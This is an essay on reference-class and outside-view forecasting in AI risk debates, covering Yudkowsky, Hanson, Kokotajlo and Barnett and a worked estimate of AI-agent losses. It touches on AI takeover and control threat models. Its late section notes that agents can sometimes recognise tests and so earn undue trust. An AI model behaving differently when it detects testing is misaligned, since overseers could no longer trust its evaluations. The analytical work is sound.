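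In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) discussed an argument by a forum user called taw, who had dismissed the idea of an AI "singularity", or runaway growth in intelligence, because it belonged with other beliefs in a coming new world, all of which had supposedly failed. Yudkowsky said he could just as easily class it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, both of which changed everything. He called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

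Yudkowsky then went back to the experiments that made the outside view popular. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it, just as they said they had done with earlier essays. Their past record predicted the result well because the new essay was much like the many they had already written. Yudkowsky argued that this success is very weak evidence that the invention of farming can predict the effects of AI, and that it certainly doesn't justify ignoring other arguments once someone has found a base rate.

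Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to accuse him of ending the conversation, because he had spent more time than most people on the details of Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't do this. Hanson also proposed comparing how well people had previously made predictions using the ideas each side relied on, such as "growth mode" or "self-improving".

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scored the predictions both men had made in passing while they argued about "foom", a sudden leap by one AI far beyond everything else. Hanson did slightly better. He correctly expected AI designs to become more alike, developers to build on each other's improvements, and computing power to matter a great deal. Yudkowsky was right that AI would arrive before simulations of human brains, and that Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, was a dead end. This gives some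 support to Hanson's preference for ideas with a good record. But his successful predictions came from ordinary economics, so they don't show that his series of four jumps is a good reference class. Also, none of the scored predictions was about foom itself.

### Kokotajlo's case for dropping the phrase

Daniel Kokotajlo once urged people to use the outside view far more, but he changed his mind because people were using the phrase for so many different things. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists uses that include extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He made a similar list for "inside view", and one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive was on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

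This matters because the experiments support using reference classes, but not every other method on the list. Someone who says that "on the outside view" an AI catastrophe is unlikely may be relying on a table of past cases, or may just find the idea weird. Kokotajlo didn't object to any of these methods when used appropriately, but he wanted people to name the one they were using.

In a critical review beneath the essay, one reader objected that people misuse many good words and that asking what someone means would be enough. Another reader still found it helpful to distinguish arguments from patterns from arguments about mechanisms. Kokotajlo thought that asking what someone means was sensible but stood by his own, stronger advice. Either approach would prevent the main mistake, and asking keeps a distinction that many people find useful.

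### Can anyone refute "AI is different"?

AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, accuses people who worry about AI of having an answer to every base rate. The essay gives three examples:

- **Control.** People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years. The worried reply that a superintelligent AI would be more capable and more alien than any of those populations.
- **Single-mindedness.** Humans and chimpanzees don't relentlessly pursue one goal. The worried reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so.
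- **Self-improvement.** The supply of computing power limits how fast AI can improve itself. The worried reply that a smarter system would get around limits that seem firm to us.

In each case, someone responds to a historical record by imagining a system powerful enough to make the record irrelevant. AgentMa calls this argument "self-sealing" because no evidence about present systems could count against it, and blames it for the gap between informed people who put the risk at 1% and others who put it at 50%. The essay adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so we should expect to do even worse at predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone. That is a good reason for humility, including for people who are confident that the risk is tiny.

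*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett and his coauthors ask for a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems, so that someone can check it in time. They don't ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists, which would be unreasonable.

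The best answer is that a known mechanism can justify leaving a reference class. A reader of AgentMa's essay accepted that earlier technologies are a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but thought it dubious to conclude from electricity and telephones that AI will never do all human mental work. It is much clearer how AI could do that work than how a telephone ever could. Engineers also predict things that have never happened, as Phaecrinon points out in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Before anyone had landed on the Moon, engineers worked out which spacecraft could do it. But they understood their spacecraft's parts far better than AI developers understand their models.

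One of AgentMa's examples has also proved easier to test than the essay suggests. In May 2026 AgentMa wrote that current systems showed no recursive self-improvement. By November METR was tentatively attributing most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. That speed-up is far from an intelligence explosion, but it is evidence from current systems that bears directly on the argument.

The two sides also often make the same predictions, and testing those predictions can't favour one side over the other. The sceptics and worried experts who debated each other in 2023 both expected very capable AI, so rapid progress alone would not refute either group.

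### Convenient classes for sceptics

Sceptics, too, can choose a class that protects their view. Taw's class of failed "new worlds" has a success rate of zero only if it leaves out the Industrial Revolution, which did bring a new world. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* repeats the critics' point that the base rate of human extinction is zero, but admits that this is only mild comfort. Any new kind of event has a base rate of zero until it first happens, as powered aeroplane flight did in 1903 after many failed attempts.

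A sceptic who predicts that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, can also explain away counterexamples after the fact. When hundreds of millions of people start using AI, the sceptic says that the number of users is the wrong measure. When programmers let AI do most of their typing, the sceptic says that programmers are unusual. Both replies are reasonable, and the evidence on working hours supports the first. But if the sceptic treats every fast case as an exception, the prediction of slow change becomes as hard to refute as the claim that a superintelligence can do anything.

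### A test for novelty arguments

A person who says that AI breaks a comparison should be able to state four things:

1. **The feature** of AI that makes the difference.
2. **The assumption** behind the old base rate that this feature breaks.
3. **The direction** in which the estimate should move.
4. **An observation** that would count against the argument.

The third part is easy to forget, but the fact that a base rate no longer applies doesn't by itself mean the true figure is higher. The fourth part should be something people could see before the feared event, because otherwise the test comes too late to be useful.

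The table applies the test to the argument about thousands of companies using the same model and to the reply about limits in AgentMa's third example.

| Part | Strong: copies share faults | Weak: it will get around any limit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Many companies run copies of one model | The system is far more intelligent than people |
| Assumption it breaks | Companies' losses are mostly independent | Whatever limit the other person has mentioned |
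| Direction | The average loss stays the same, but very large total losses become more likely | Towards more risk, by any amount |
| Observation against it | Customers of one model fail together no more often than customers of different models | None, because a system that fails to get around a limit was not intelligent enough |

An insurer could check the first argument against a few years of claims. The second needs to be more specific before anyone can check it. Someone might argue that AI systems doing research will find methods that need less computing power (the feature), so the supply of chips will no longer limit the pace of progress (the assumption), and progress will be faster than the growth in chips would suggest (the direction). If a laboratory had AI do most of its research and still progressed no faster than its supply of chips grew, that would count against the argument.

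Naming the assumption also shows which comparisons still hold. Identical copies of an AI system can fail together, which undermines a comparison with car drivers, who crash independently. This undermines a comparison with ordinary software much less, because software companies also send identical copies to everyone, and the record of past software failures already reflects the effects. Anyone who argues that AI is different therefore needs to specify what it is different from.

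Some arguments pass only part of the test. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers will get "one try" at making a superintelligence safe. They name a feature (the system could kill everyone), a broken assumption (that people can learn from failures) and a direction. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and argue that AI systems in a similar position would give people time to find and correct problems.

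If safety methods kept working on systems that could resist control in some situations, that would count against the "one try" argument. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is weak evidence, because the company could have switched off any of those models. More capable systems may provide better evidence, but the last step to a system that nobody could stop can't be tested safely.

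People who defend a reference class should likewise be able to name the cause that the old cases share with the new one, and say what evidence would lead them to give the class up.

### Choosing and weighting classes

*Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023) quotes Kahneman on whether the right class for a director's next film is the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre. He said there was no single answer and suggested looking at the statistics for several classes. If they agree, he said, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. Agreement is less reassuring when the classes share most of their cases, because their statistics would then be similar anyway.

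When reference classes give different estimates, the forecaster can weight them. In *Model combination and adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) recommends combining several classes into a first estimate and then adjusting it for what is known about the case, particularly when no single method is likely to be accurate. Muehlhauser considers a class most useful when its cases are causally similar in structure to the new one. Consistent with this, forecasts of film revenue improved when researchers gave more weight to similar films.

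*Combining forecasts* describes a rough way to weight reference classes, which is to score each one out of ten for closeness and for number of cases, and use the scores as weights. Its example is whether a book would stay in the top three of a bestseller list. The class with the most cases was the least like that book, while a much closer class contained only two books. For AI, a forecaster could judge closeness by asking whether the same things cause and limit the harm in AI and the reference class, and whether people would notice it equally fast.

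Splitting a question into parts, each with its own reference class, often helps more than searching for one perfect class. Nothing in history closely resembles an AI agent that runs a company's payments, but there are good records of how often software fails and how quickly businesses adopt new tools. One common mistake is to leave out a route to the outcome, which makes the total too low. Another is to treat connected parts as independent. To avoid this, forecasters should estimate each part on the assumption that the earlier parts have gone as described.

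It also helps to choose the classes, their weights and the rules for counting cases before looking up any base rates. Yudkowsky explained in 2005 that someone who already has an answer in mind will find some cases more relevant than others. Writing the choices down first and asking someone else to do the counting makes it harder to favor cases that support that answer. These steps can't remove the problem when everyone already knows the record, as with human extinction, but a forecaster can then at least publish the result for every class considered.

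### A worked question: a billion-dollar loss by the end of 2028

Suppose two people disagree about whether an AI agent will cause a billion-dollar loss by the end of 2028. They first agree on what counts. A single fault or decision must cause at least $1 billion of direct losses in 2027 or 2028, an AI agent must have taken the damaging action without human approval, and deliberate attacks don't count. They then split the question into three parts. All the numbers below are invented.

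1. **How many accidental software failures will cost at least $1 billion?** The class is past software failures, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. If there were five in the last 20 years, we should expect 0.5 in two years.
2. **What share of the software that could do such damage will AI agents be running?** The class is the spread of earlier business software, which suggests an average of 10% over the two years.
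3. **How often do agents cause such failures, compared with ordinary software doing the same work?** No single class fits well, so they use three.

| Class for the third part | Failure rate compared with ordinary software | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of business software | 1 | 5 |
| Automated trading systems in their first years | 4 | 3 |
| Staff who have just been given the same access | 0.5 | 2 |

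New software gets the most weight because it also runs as identical copies and companies control its access in similar ways. Trading systems act quickly without asking anyone. New staff choose their own actions, as agents do, but they work slowly and make their mistakes separately. The weighted average is (5 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 1.8. The expected number of such losses caused by agents is then:

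0.5 × 10% × 1.8 = 0.09

If the losses occur at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.09), or about 9%.

To find out which part drives the result, they change one part at a time and leave the others alone:

| Part | Low | High | Chance of a billion-dollar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software failures in two years | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5% to 13% |
| Share run by agents | 5% | 20% | 4% to 16% |
| Agents' failure rate compared with ordinary software | 0.5 | 4 | 2% to 18% |

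The third part affects the answer most. Moving it from its low value to its high value makes the loss about seven times as likely, compared with less than four times for the second part and less than three for the first. It is also the easiest part to cheat on. A forecaster who saw the failure rates first and then gave trading systems a weight of 8 and the others 1 each would raise the answer from 9% to 15%.

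Novelty arguments also belong in the third part. Copying shouldn't raise the estimate much, because the record of software failures already includes faults that hit many customers at once. A stronger argument is that agents can sometimes recognise tests, so companies may trust them more than they should. If that tripled agents' failure rate, from 1.8 times that of ordinary software to 5.4 times, the chance of a billion-dollar loss would rise to about 24%. Evidence that agents fail no more often at work than in tests would count against this argument. Someone could also argue that the estimate should be lower because companies will give agents much less access than ordinary software gets.

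The two people may still disagree, but they now know what to measure. Billion-dollar losses are too rare to measure agents' failure rate by 2028, but $1 million losses should be common enough to count. If agents caused 30 such losses in 2027 and ordinary software would have caused 10 doing the same work, the ratio would be 3 and the original two-year estimate would become about 14%. This assumes the ratio is the same for large and small losses, and anyone who thinks it isn't should say which feature of AI makes the difference.
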